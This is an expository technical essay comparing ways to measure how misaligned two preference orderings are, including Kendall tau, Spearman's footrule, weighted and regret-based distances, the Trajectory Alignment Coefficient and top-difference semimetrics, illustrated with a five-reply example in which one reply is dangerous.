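# Choosing a metric for how misaligned two preference orderings are

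## Orderings, utilities and regret: what a distance between preferences must capture

A measure of misalignment assigns a number to how far apart two preference orderings are, usually a person's and an AI system's. Researchers use such numbers to compare methods of training an assistant, and to judge whether a learned stand-in for human judgement is accurate enough to train a system against. Common descriptions of the alignment problem presuppose such a measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues against treating human preferences as basic, observes that researchers typically describe goal misgeneralisation (a system pursuing an unintended goal once it leaves the conditions of its training) as a mismatch between a learned utility function and the intended one. The remedy is then to make the two functions match closely, but the description does not specify how closely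 or how to measure the match.

Two systems can disagree with the same person in very different ways. One may have odd tastes about things that hardly matter, while another shares nearly all of the person's tastes but wants one terrible thing. A metric has to reduce each disagreement to a single number, and reasonable formulas differ on which disagreement is worse, even in tiny cases. Ha and Haddawy (1998), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, compared three people's rankings of an evening out in Milwaukee. Xaviera likes a blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Zelda has the reverse order, and Yvette puts basketball first, then the pub, then the film. If we count the pairs of options on which two people disagree, Yvette is closer to Xaviera than Zelda is, because Yvette disagrees with Xaviera on two of the three pairs and Zelda disagrees on all three. If we add up how many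 places each option moves, Yvette and Zelda are equally far from Xaviera, both at the maximum distance. Ha and Haddawy left open which measure to use.

### Preference orderings

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse, using the relation "at least as good as", called weak preference. A person strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other. Decision theorists usually require completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An ordering with both properties is a weak order, which may contain ties, and a weak order without ties is a linear order. An ordering that is transitive but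 not complete leaves some pairs unranked. It is called a preorder if distinct outcomes may tie, and a partial order if they may not.

A tie is a judgement that two things are equally good, whereas a gap is the absence of a judgement. Gaps are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds. Some have a single answer that reflection would uncover, some could be resolved in several ways, and some perhaps cannot be resolved, as when someone is unable to say whether the destruction of the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. People also leave gaps because they don't need a complete ranking. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best has no need to rank the other four.

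A distance that takes two complete rankings as input requires someone to fill in any missing comparisons, and choices are a poor guide to how. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. If she had no preference between the cities, the data still records her choice as a preference, and a system trained on that data can disagree with her about a ranking she never held.

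### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. On the weakest, ordinal reading, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any renumbering that preserves the order represents the same preferences, and averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two coin flips. A flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from a flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second flip's average to 5, so it now beats the first.

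Numbers that do support averaging come from preferences over lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed later. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must sit at 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must sit at 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and in general $u$ and $u'$ do so exactly when

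$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

So the zero point and the unit are arbitrary and can be set separately for each person. Two travellers may have the same preferences over all these cities and lotteries even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

Subtracting one agent's raw utilities from another's therefore gives a meaningless number, so distances that use utilities rescale them first. Ha and Haddawy rescaled each utility function to run from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, Xaviera gives outcomes a, b and c the utilities 0, 1 and 2, and Yvette gives them 1, 3 and 4. After rescaling, the two differ only on b, which has utility 1/2 for Xaviera and 2/3 for Yvette. Because they rank the three outcomes identically, a distance between rankings of outcomes would miss that they disagree about some gambles. Offered a 60% chance of c and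 a 40% chance of a, Xaviera would choose the gamble over getting b for certain, but Yvette would not.

The rescaling is itself a choice, and Ha and Haddawy called definitions that depend on it "rather ad-hoc". Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) made the choice explicit in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They subtract a constant $c(u)$ from each utility function, divide by the size $m(u - c(u))$ of what remains, and take half the size of the difference between the two results as the distance. Different choices of $m$ give weight to different outcomes. The construction guarantees that only identical preferences count as perfectly aligned and only opposite ones as perfectly misaligned, but the distances in between still depend on $c$ and $m$.

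### Rewards, policies and regret

Many AI systems act in steps, and their designers attach numbers to the steps. The standard model is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. A policy $\pi$ says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The return of a particular history is its discounted sum of rewards,

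$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Averaging the return over the histories that a policy may produce gives the policy's value, $J(\pi)$. In this way a reward function also yields a preference ordering, one over policies, and two reward functions that look quite unlike each other can yield the same one.

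Regret turns a difference in standards into a loss. Write $J_1$ for value by the person's reward function and $J_2$ for value by the agent's. The regret of moving from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ is

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2),$$

and most often $\pi_1$ is the person's best policy and $\pi_2$ the agent's. Because the unit of $J_1$ is arbitrary, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, scale this loss by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve, $\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)$. The ratio is normalised regret. Worst-case regret is the largest normalised regret over every move from one policy to another that the agent's reward function rates as no worse.

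All of this concerns what an agent would do if it pursued its preferences well. Real agents also make mistakes, which can look like misaligned preferences from outside, and loss computed from an agent's actual behaviour mixes the two. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a seafront road. A car may take the motorway against its passenger's wishes because it values the journey differently, or take the wrong road because it cannot work out which is best. The paper measures alignment and capability separately, and requires that any value of one can occur with any value of the other.

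### Metrics and pseudometrics

In mathematics, a distance $d$ counts as a metric if, for all $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y) \geq 0$, and $d(x,x) = 0$;
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$ (symmetry);
- $d(x,z) \leq d(x,y) + d(y,z)$ (the triangle inequality);
- $d(x,y) = 0$ only if $x$ and $y$ are identical.

A pseudometric satisfies every condition except the last, so two different objects can be at distance zero. There is little reason to drop that condition for bare rankings, since two different rankings are two different preferences. It is a problem for utilities and rewards, because doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does potential shaping, a more elaborate change that never alters which policies are best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore want reward functions that are equivalent in this sense to have distance zero, which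 requires a pseudometric rather than a metric.

Straight-line distance between lists of rewards does not reliably measure how much two preference orderings differ. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function $R$ and its multiple $cR$ order all policies identically for any positive $c$, yet the distance between them grows without limit as $c$ increases. Meanwhile, $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ order policies in opposite ways, but the distance between them approaches zero as $\epsilon$ does.

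The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward function is hard to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one proxy within some small $\epsilon$ of it and comparing every later candidate only with the proxy, because a candidate's distance from the truth can exceed its distance from the proxy by at most $\epsilon$. Symmetry is less suited to measuring harm. A person may lose a great deal by following an agent's standard, even if following hers would lose almost nothing by the agent's standard. A symmetric distance gives one number for both directions, but the person has reason to care only about her own loss.

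### Two agents and five replies

Consider an assistant that can give a user one of five replies. Four are good, to slightly different degrees, and the fifth, E, is dangerous. The user's utilities and those of two possible agents are:

| Reply | User | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| E | −100 | −100 | 11 |

Agent 1 reverses the four good replies and keeps the dangerous one last, giving the order D, C, B, A, E. Agent 2 keeps the good replies in the user's order but puts the dangerous one first, giving E, A, B, C, D. Each column has its own arbitrary unit and zero, so the 11 in Agent 2's column does not mean that E is worth slightly more to Agent 2 than A is to the user.

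There is a single decision here and nothing follows it, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the stateless case. A policy is a choice of reply, possibly random, and its value is the expected utility of that reply. Giving C when A was available, for instance, lowers the user's utility by 2. The range from her best reply to her worst is 110, so the normalised regret is about 0.02. Without E, the range is only 3, and the normalised regret of the same reply is about 0.67. Normalising removes the arbitrary unit, but it also makes the size of an ordinary mistake depend on how bad the worst available outcome is.

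Which agent is further from the user? Agent 1 reverses every comparison among the good replies, and these are the comparisons that would come up daily if the assistant never had a dangerous reply available. Agent 2 gets all of these comparisons right but misplaces one item.

### Questions for any measure

Formulas for ranking the two agents need inputs that vary in how hard they are to obtain. Ordinal measures need only rankings. Others need utilities, or the probabilities with which actions lead to states. Nearly all need the person's own preferences as the standard for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues note are rarely available outside benchmarks. Requiring more detail about those preferences can make them impossible to infer reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who infers a person's rewards by watching her learn a task. They arranged measures of the observer's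 error from weak, which require a match only on the best action, to strong, which require a match on the whole reward function. If the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time, the observer can also shrink the weak error by assuming that her last action was her favourite. They proved that no method can guarantee this for the strong measures.

A measure also ignores some differences between orderings. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) proposes one score that counts only violations of strict preferences, and another that adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for disagreements that involve ties. Ignoring everything below the first choice is more consequential. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but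 if A is unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. For similar reasons, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward function by how it ranks a whole set of trajectories, not just the top ones.

A measure also depends on which situations it averages over and how it weights them. Sourbut and colleagues normally give every outcome some weight. They considered weighting only the outcomes that self-interested agents would reach, but decided against it because those outcomes depend on how capable the agents are. Equal weights can be misleading when the stakes differ. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the share $\epsilon$ of benchmark tasks on which a model misbehaves with the expected harm $\epsilon r^t$, where the harm per incident grows by a factor $r$ each period as models become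 more capable. If the share halves each year while the harm per incident triples, the benchmark shows steady improvement even though expected harm rises by half every year.

The last question is whether a small distance bounds the harm. Misalignment can sometimes help, and a small error can sometimes do great harm. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes Alice, who prefers route 1 to route 2 to route 3 but mistakes route 2 for the best one time in ten. A map service that ranks route 3 above route 2 shows her only routes 1 and 3, and she then picks correctly every time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which slightly confusing what people value for itself with what they value as a means leads to severe misalignment. In simulated control tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026)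 found correlations of only −0.08 and +0.08 between a reward function's distance from the reference and the relative task score of the policy trained on it. Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric sound if it guarantees that normalised regret is at most some constant $U$ times the distance, for every pair of reward functions and every change of policy that the agent's rewards favour. The guarantee is more informative when $U$ is small. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so a guarantee with $U = 50$ is uninformative for any two reward functions more than 0.02 apart.

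## Kendall tau: counting the pairs on which two rankings disagree

The simplest ordinal measure goes through every pair of outcomes and counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Statisticians call this count the Kendall tau distance, after Maurice Kendall, who published the matching correlation coefficient in 1938. (Gustav Fechner had proposed something similar in 1897.) If $\sigma(i)$ is the place of outcome $i$ in one ranking and $\tau(i)$ its place in the other, with 1 at the top, then

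$$K(\sigma,\tau) = \#\{(i,j) : \sigma(i)<\sigma(j) \text{ and } \tau(i)>\tau(j)\}.$$

This count is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring outcomes that turns one ranking into the other. With $n$ outcomes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and dividing the count by this total gives $\bar K$, the share of pairs on which the rankings disagree. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. Kendall's correlation coefficient, $1-2\bar K$, rescales this share to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Developers of reward models use the term "pairwise accuracy" for $1-\bar K$, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree.

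The five replies form ten pairs. Agent 1, with the order D, C, B, A, E, inverts all six pairs of good replies and none of the four pairs that include E, so its distance from the user is 0.6. Agent 2, with the order E, A, B, C, D, inverts only the four pairs that include E, so its distance is 0.4. Agent 2 is therefore closer to the user by this measure, although it is the dangerous agent. If each agent gives its favourite reply, Agent 1 gives D, with a normalised regret of 3/110 (about 0.03), and Agent 2 gives E, with a normalised regret of 1.

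Adding outcomes makes the problem worse. An agent that moves the worst outcome to the top and keeps the rest in order inverts $n-1$ pairs, which is a share of $2/n$. The distance is 2% with 100 replies and 0.2% with 1,000, but the agent picks the worst reply in both cases. An agent that reverses everything except the worst outcome has a distance of $(n-2)/n$, or 98% with 100 replies, even if the user barely cares about the differences it gets wrong. If the user's second choice is almost as bad as her last, an agent that swaps her top two inverts only one pair but gives her an outcome almost as bad as the worst one. So no fixed multiple of the share can bound normalised regret for every number of outcomes.

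### Why the axioms lead to a plain count

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed some conditions that a distance between rankings ought to satisfy, and showed that only the Kendall tau distance satisfies them all. He later developed the argument with Laurie Snell, and the conditions usually carry both names. Kemeny allowed ties, but Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, work with rankings that have none, where the conditions are easier to follow:

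- The distance is a metric.
- Relabelling the outcomes does not change it.
- Distances add up along a line. A ranking lies between two others if, on every pair of outcomes, it agrees with at least one of them. The distance between the outer two must then equal the sum of their distances to the middle one.
- The smallest distance between two different rankings is 1, which only fixes the unit.

Three outcomes are enough to show why these conditions force a plain count. The relabelling condition means that the distance added by swapping two neighbours can depend only on where in the ranking the swap happens. Call this distance $c_1$ for the top two places and $c_2$ for the bottom two. One route from $abc$ to $cba$ goes through $bac$ and $bca$, and has length $c_1+c_2+c_1$. Another goes through $acb$ and $cab$, and has length $c_2+c_1+c_2$. Both routes run along a line, so both lengths must equal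 the distance from $abc$ to $cba$, which gives $c_1=c_2$. In a longer ranking, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places, so every swap of neighbours adds the same distance.

The relabelling condition is reasonable for elections, which were Kemeny's concern, because no candidate should get special treatment. It is a poor fit for the five replies because it requires a swap of D and E to count the same as a swap of C and D, although the first puts a dangerous reply above a good one and the second is a matter of taste. A measure that penalizes mistakes about E more heavily violates the condition. A measure that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily can satisfy it, but then distances no longer add up along every line.

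### Ties and missing comparisons

Suppose the user strictly prefers A to B and an agent is indifferent between them. The pair is not inverted, but the two do not fully agree either. Ronald Fagin and co-authors dealt with such cases by charging a penalty $p$ between 0 and 1. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give the formula as

$$K^{(p)} = |D| + p\,(|R_1|+|R_2|),$$

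where $D$ is the set of pairs in opposite order, $R_1$ the pairs tied only in the first ranking, and $R_2$ the pairs tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both cost nothing.

If $p$ is below 0.5, the triangle inequality fails. Take three rankings of two outcomes: A above B, A tied with B, and B above A. The first and last are 1 apart, but their distances to the tied ranking add up to only $2p$, which is less than 1. With $p=0$, the tied ranking is at distance zero from both, even though they are opposites. This failure undermines Gleave and co-authors' suggested method of comparing candidates to a proxy instead of to the true preferences.

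When $p$ is small but positive, $K^{(p)}$ can violate the triangle inequality only by a bounded factor. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) showed that a distance satisfies a relaxed polygonal inequality (a looser triangle inequality that covers detours with any number of stops) exactly when it lies between constant multiples of some metric. $K^{(1/2)}$ is a metric, and $K^{(p)}$ lies between $2p\,K^{(1/2)}$ and $K^{(1/2)}$. The direct distance between two rankings is therefore at most $1/(2p)$ times the length of a detour. With $p=0.25$, for example, an error bound obtained through a proxy could be too small by up to a factor of 2.

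At $p=0.5$, the penalty for a tied pair is the probability that breaking the tie by coin flip would invert the pair. An agent that is indifferent among all five replies then has a distance of 5 out of 10 from the user, further than Agent 2, which has a distance of 4. But Agent 2 always gives the dangerous reply, while the indifferent agent gives it one time in five if it picks at random. The user's normalised regret from that random choice is about 0.21.

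Fagin and co-authors also defined a Hausdorff version, $|D|+\max(|R_1|,|R_2|)$, which in effect breaks ties in the least favourable way. It puts the indifferent agent at distance 10, as far away as an agent with the user's ranking reversed. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that several metrics for tied rankings stay within constant multiples of each other. That is reassuring when merging many rankings into one, but a factor of 2 can easily change which of two agents is closer.

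Pairs that a person has not compared need different treatment from ties, because ties are transitive and missing comparisons are not. Someone may be unable to rank a trip to Lisbon against a trip to Barcelona, and still be unable to when the Lisbon trip gets slightly cheaper, even though she prefers the cheaper Lisbon trip to the original one. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* therefore separates ties from incomparable pairs. It assumes that a voter accepts any order that does not contradict her stated preferences, so incomparable pairs add nothing to the distance. This is fair to an agent, which cannot violate a preference that nobody holds. But it also puts a person with no stated preferences at distance zero from every agent, so a small distance may reflect only how few preferences she has stated.

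Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* recommends a measure due to Kenneth Bogart for orderings with gaps. It adds half a point for each pair on which one party has a strict preference and the other does not. For ties, this is the same as setting $p=0.5$. But as Rast notes, the measure treats a tie and a missing comparison the same way, which may not be what one wants.

### Counting places instead of pairs

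Spearman's footrule, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, adds up how many places each outcome moves:

$$F(\sigma,\tau)=\sum_i |\sigma(i)-\tau(i)|.$$

For Agent 1, A and D each move three places, B and C each move one, and E stays put, so the footrule distance is 8. For Agent 2, E moves up four places and the other four replies each move down one, which also totals 8. The footrule gives E's four-place move more weight than Kendall tau does, but only enough to tie the two agents.

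The two measures can never differ by much. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that for any two rankings without ties

$$K \le F \le 2K.$$

Agent 2 is at the upper limit, with a footrule of 8 and a Kendall distance of 4, while Agent 1 has 8 and 6. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, consider this closeness an advantage, because a method that works for one measure then gives approximate results for the other. For example, finding the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to many others is computationally hard, but the ranking with the smallest total footrule can be found efficiently, and its total Kendall distance is at most twice the minimum. For measuring harm, though, the inequality means that the footrule has the same weakness as the pair count. When an agent moves the worst of 100 replies to the top, the footrule is 198 out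 of a possible 5,000, or about 4%.

### Weights on places and items

Web search researchers met a version of this problem early, since a mistake in the first result matters more than one in the ninth. Farnoud and co-authors illustrate it with a list of the world's ten best cities to live in, headed by Melbourne and Vienna, with Toronto and Calgary fourth and fifth. Swapping either pair changes the Kendall distance by 1, although readers notice the change at the top much more quickly. They also note that Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents while Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, so swapping the Canadian pair should arguably count for less for that reason too.

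Kumar and Vassilvitskii combine several such considerations in one formula. Each inverted pair contributes

$$w_i\,w_j\;\bar p_i\,\bar p_j\;D_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of item $i$, $\bar p_i$ is the average cost per place of the move that item $i$ makes, and $D_{ij}$ is how different the two items are. With every term set to 1, the sum is the ordinary Kendall distance. A weighted footrule exists as well, and the two stay within a factor of 3 of each other.

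Weighting places alone changes little for the five replies. In one experiment, Kumar and Vassilvitskii set the penalty for a swap to the click-through rate it loses. Users clicked on the first result 48.8% of the time, the second 14.6% and the third 8.9%. With those steeply falling penalties, Agent 1 scores about 0.055 and Agent 2, the dangerous one, is still closer at about 0.048. The order changes only when almost all the penalty is on first place. If swapping the top two places has a penalty of 1 and every other swap has a penalty of 0, Agent 1 scores 0.11 and Agent 2 scores 0.25.

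Rast defends position-sensitive measures for many cases, although the options a person ranks highest are not always the ones whose order matters most. When only pizza and steak are left, their order matters more to Mary, who likes them best, than to John, who likes them least. If each person's own ranking determines the weights, the distance from John to Mary can differ from the distance from Mary to John. Rast accepts this asymmetry.

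But he also gives a case where a disagreement lower in the ranking may be more serious. Politicians rank four responses to a country building nuclear weapons: sanctions, diplomatic pressure, the threat of military intervention, and air strikes without warning. Two politicians who differ on the order of the last two may have the more serious disagreement, because those options can kill people. He proposes letting the weights depart from the ranking, which requires someone to supply them.

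Item weights can single out the dangerous reply, E. If each good reply has a weight of 1 and E has a weight of $w$, Agent 1 scores 6 and Agent 2 scores $4w$, so Agent 2 is more distant when $w$ exceeds 1.5. The formula does not determine whether $w$ should be 2 or 200.

### Weighting each pair by what is at stake

If we know the user's utilities, we can use them as weights by setting $D_{ij}$ to the gap between the user's utilities for the two replies and leaving the other terms at 1. The six gaps among the good replies add up to 10. The gaps between E and the good replies (110, 109, 108 and 107) add up to 434. Dividing by the total of 444 gives Agent 1 a score of 10/444, or 2.3%, and Agent 2 a score of 434/444, or 97.7%. These scores match the harm much better than 0.6 and 0.4 did. Bhamidipati and Pal proposed a similar change for a different purpose in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*.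 Their generalised Kendall distance takes account of the spacing between scores as well as their order.

Rescaling the user's utilities, or shifting them all by a constant, does not change the weighted percentages. The weighted count also satisfies the triangle inequality as long as the weights stay fixed, as Kumar and Vassilvitskii proved for any choice of $D_{ij}$. Breaking the user's ties either way does not change the count, because two replies she values equally have a gap of zero. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) objects that Kumar and Vassilvitskii break ties arbitrarily, but this is not a problem for the user's ties.

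The weighted sum also bounds the user's loss, which the plain count does not. Suppose the agent picks reply $x$ when the user would have picked $y$. Then the agent ranks $x$ above $y$ and the user ranks $y$ above $x$, so the pair is inverted and its gap, which is the user's loss, is included in the sum. The loss therefore cannot exceed the sum of the inverted gaps, whichever replies are available. For Agent 1, the loss is 3 and the sum is 10.

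The guarantee applies to the sum, not the percentage. Suppose there are fifty equally good replies and fifty equally terrible ones, and an agent moves one terrible reply to the top but otherwise agrees with the user. It inverts 50 of the 2,500 good–terrible pairs, so it scores only 2% even though its top choice is as bad as possible. The guarantee also covers only choices between outcomes that are certain. Two people with the same ranking can still disagree about gambles, as Xaviera and Yvette did, even though the weighted count between them is zero.

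The larger problem is that a ranking does not contain the utilities. Suppose E were merely the dullest reply, with a utility of 6 instead of −100. The user's ranking would be the same, but the gaps involving E would add up to 10, and both agents would score 50%. Whether Agent 2 is dangerous or just a little annoying depends entirely on E's utility, which can't be recovered from rankings of the five replies, however many we collect. It would help to ask the user about risks, such as what chance of E she would accept to get A instead of D.

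Rast also worries that utility differences are usable here only if they are comparable across people. This applies to measures that compare one party's utility differences with the other's. A measure of harm to the user avoids that comparison because it needs only her utility differences and the agent's ranking. But it is one-sided, since by Agent 2's own utilities the user's ranking scores 50%, not 97.7%.

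### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The plain pair count is now in use as a tool for designing reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, for engineers who must write a reward function that reflects someone else's preferences. The items in the ranking are trajectories, meaning complete records of what an agent did, or probability distributions over trajectories. A domain expert first says which of two trajectories is better, for a number of pairs. The engineer then computes the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward function, which gives a second ordering of the same pairs. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of his correlation that adjusts for ties:

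$$\mathrm{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in opposite order, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the expert. The result ranges from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full disagreement. The calculation leaves out pairs that the expert did not compare.

TAC has practical advantages over distances between reward functions. It does not require the true reward function, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change it. Potential shaping does not change it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping shifts a trajectory's return by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so under this condition the shifts cancel when the pair is compared.

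In the paper's driving example, a reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The person's ordering and the reward function's agree on five of six pairs, so the score is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The inverted pair determines whether the car sets off despite a 10% chance of crashing, but it lowers the score no more than any other inverted pair would. On the five replies, TAC gives Agent 1 a score of −0.2 and the dangerous Agent 2 a score of 0.2.

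Muslimani and co-authors tested TAC with 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning. For a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water, participants repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw TAC scores, and 95% when they saw both the scores and a chart of the two rankings. Reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the scores and 1.83 with the scores and chart. Participants also worked faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The "expert" in this study was the task's own performance measure, so the results show how useful TAC is when the reference ranking is free of noise.

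In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a human expert, who was one of the researchers, labelled 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners then tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. Landers trained on the final reward functions reached the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen TAC scores, and 20% of the time when they had seen only the returns. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants with TAC still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

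To spare people that work, the same paper trains reward models to maximise Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient. Each pair scores close to 1 if the model gives the preferred trajectory a much higher return than the other, and close to −1 if it gives it a much lower return. Near −1 the score barely changes as the returns change, so training does little to correct the pairs that the model gets most badly wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, those pairs still have a strong effect on training.

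The flat curve is an advantage if the label was an error. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it led to average best laps of 270.7 seconds, against 277.7 for cross-entropy. But a confident mistake about a real danger produces the same flat curve as a mislabelled clip, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

### Ranking every trajectory or training a policy

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox and Emma Brunskill, uses TAC as its main measure of success. The researchers learn reward functions from preferences over imagined trajectories, then compare each one with a known true reward function on 500 simulated trajectories from pandemic regulation, insulin dosing or motorway traffic. On one insulin objective, the method scored 0.85 when a language model used a realistic written description to label preferences.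 Asking a language model to write the reward function from the same description scored 0.27.

The researchers use TAC instead of training a policy on the learned reward function and scoring it by the true one, because training in these simulators takes a lot of compute and finding a truly optimal policy is infeasible. They also argue that TAC is a strong measure of alignment on a large and diverse set of trajectories, because it evaluates how the reward functions rank all the trajectories, not just the top ones.

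The first reason is sound, as an insulin simulation that runs for 5,760 steps shows. The second is partly right. A policy's score depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward function, and it doesn't show what the agent would do if its favourite option became unavailable. The lower part of the ranking also matters while an agent is still learning, when it mostly chooses among mediocre trajectories.

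As an argument about harm, however, it has the same arithmetic problem as the five replies. Five hundred trajectories form 124,750 pairs. A reward function that ranks the worst trajectory first and orders the rest correctly inverts 499 of those pairs, for a TAC of 0.992. That is higher than any score the method achieved on the insulin task, yet an agent that maximised this reward function would aim for the worst trajectory in the set.

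Such an isolated error may be rare. The learned reward functions are weighted sums of a few features, so a function that badly overrates one trajectory will usually overrate similar ones too, and TAC will fall if the sample contains enough of them. TAC therefore depends heavily on the sample. Muslimani and co-authors recommended collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on several different reward functions, because a narrow sample can miss misalignment outside it. The 500 trajectories came instead from successive stages of training on the true reward function. They include clumsy early attempts but no examples of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is the kind of behaviour a flawed reward function would produce.

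The evidence that TAC is useful also comes from trained policies, since both user studies evaluated reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them. The Lunar Lander results show that fitting the expert's comparisons is not enough by itself. Landers trained on reward models that Soft-TAC had fitted to the 148 labelled pairs reached the pad 70% of the time, while those trained on the simulator's built-in reward function always did. TAC takes little enough compute to screen many candidate reward functions, but a high score is weak evidence about the one trajectory that a capable agent will pick.

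## Top-difference distances: comparing what each ordering would choose

A ranking affects the world only through choices from whatever options are available. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, therefore object to measuring distance by counting the pairs of options that two rankings order differently. In one of their examples, from the 2020 US presidential election, two voters who both rank Trump first and Biden second, and disagree only about which minor candidate comes last, vote the same way. Two voters who disagree only about the order of Trump and Biden vote for different candidates, but the Kendall tau distance is 1 in both cases.

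They propose comparing what two orderings would choose from every possible menu, where a menu is any set of at least two available outcomes. Let $M(S,\succsim)$ be the items in menu $S$ that have nothing in $S$ ranked above them. The distance counts the items that one ordering would choose and the other would not, and adds up the counts:

$$D(\succsim,\trianglerighteq)=\sum_{S}\bigl|M(S,\succsim)\,\triangle\,M(S,\trianglerighteq)\bigr|.$$

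The symbol $\triangle$ denotes the items in exactly one of the two sets. Nishimura and Ok call $D$ the top-difference semimetric, using "semimetric" to mean a pseudometric. If both orderings rank every pair of items without ties, each menu adds 0 when the choices match and 2 when they differ.

The five replies form 26 menus of at least two replies, and each menu on which an agent and the user choose differently adds 2 to the distance. Agent 1 reverses the good replies, so it chooses differently from the user whenever at least two of them are available. This happens on 22 menus, for a distance of 44. Agent 2 chooses differently whenever E is available, which happens on 15 menus, for a distance of 30. The maximum, for a fully reversed ranking, is 52. Agent 2, the dangerous one, is therefore still closer to the user than Agent 1 under this metric.

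### What a small distance guarantees

For complete rankings without ties, $D$ is also a weighted pair count. Swapping the items in places $k$ and $k+1$ of an $n$-item ranking gives a distance of $2^{n-k}$, which halves with each place down the list. With five items, swapping the top two changes the choice on eight menus and gives a distance of 16, while swapping the bottom two changes it on one menu and gives a distance of 2. Agent 2's ranking moves E from last place to first, so its distance is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30.

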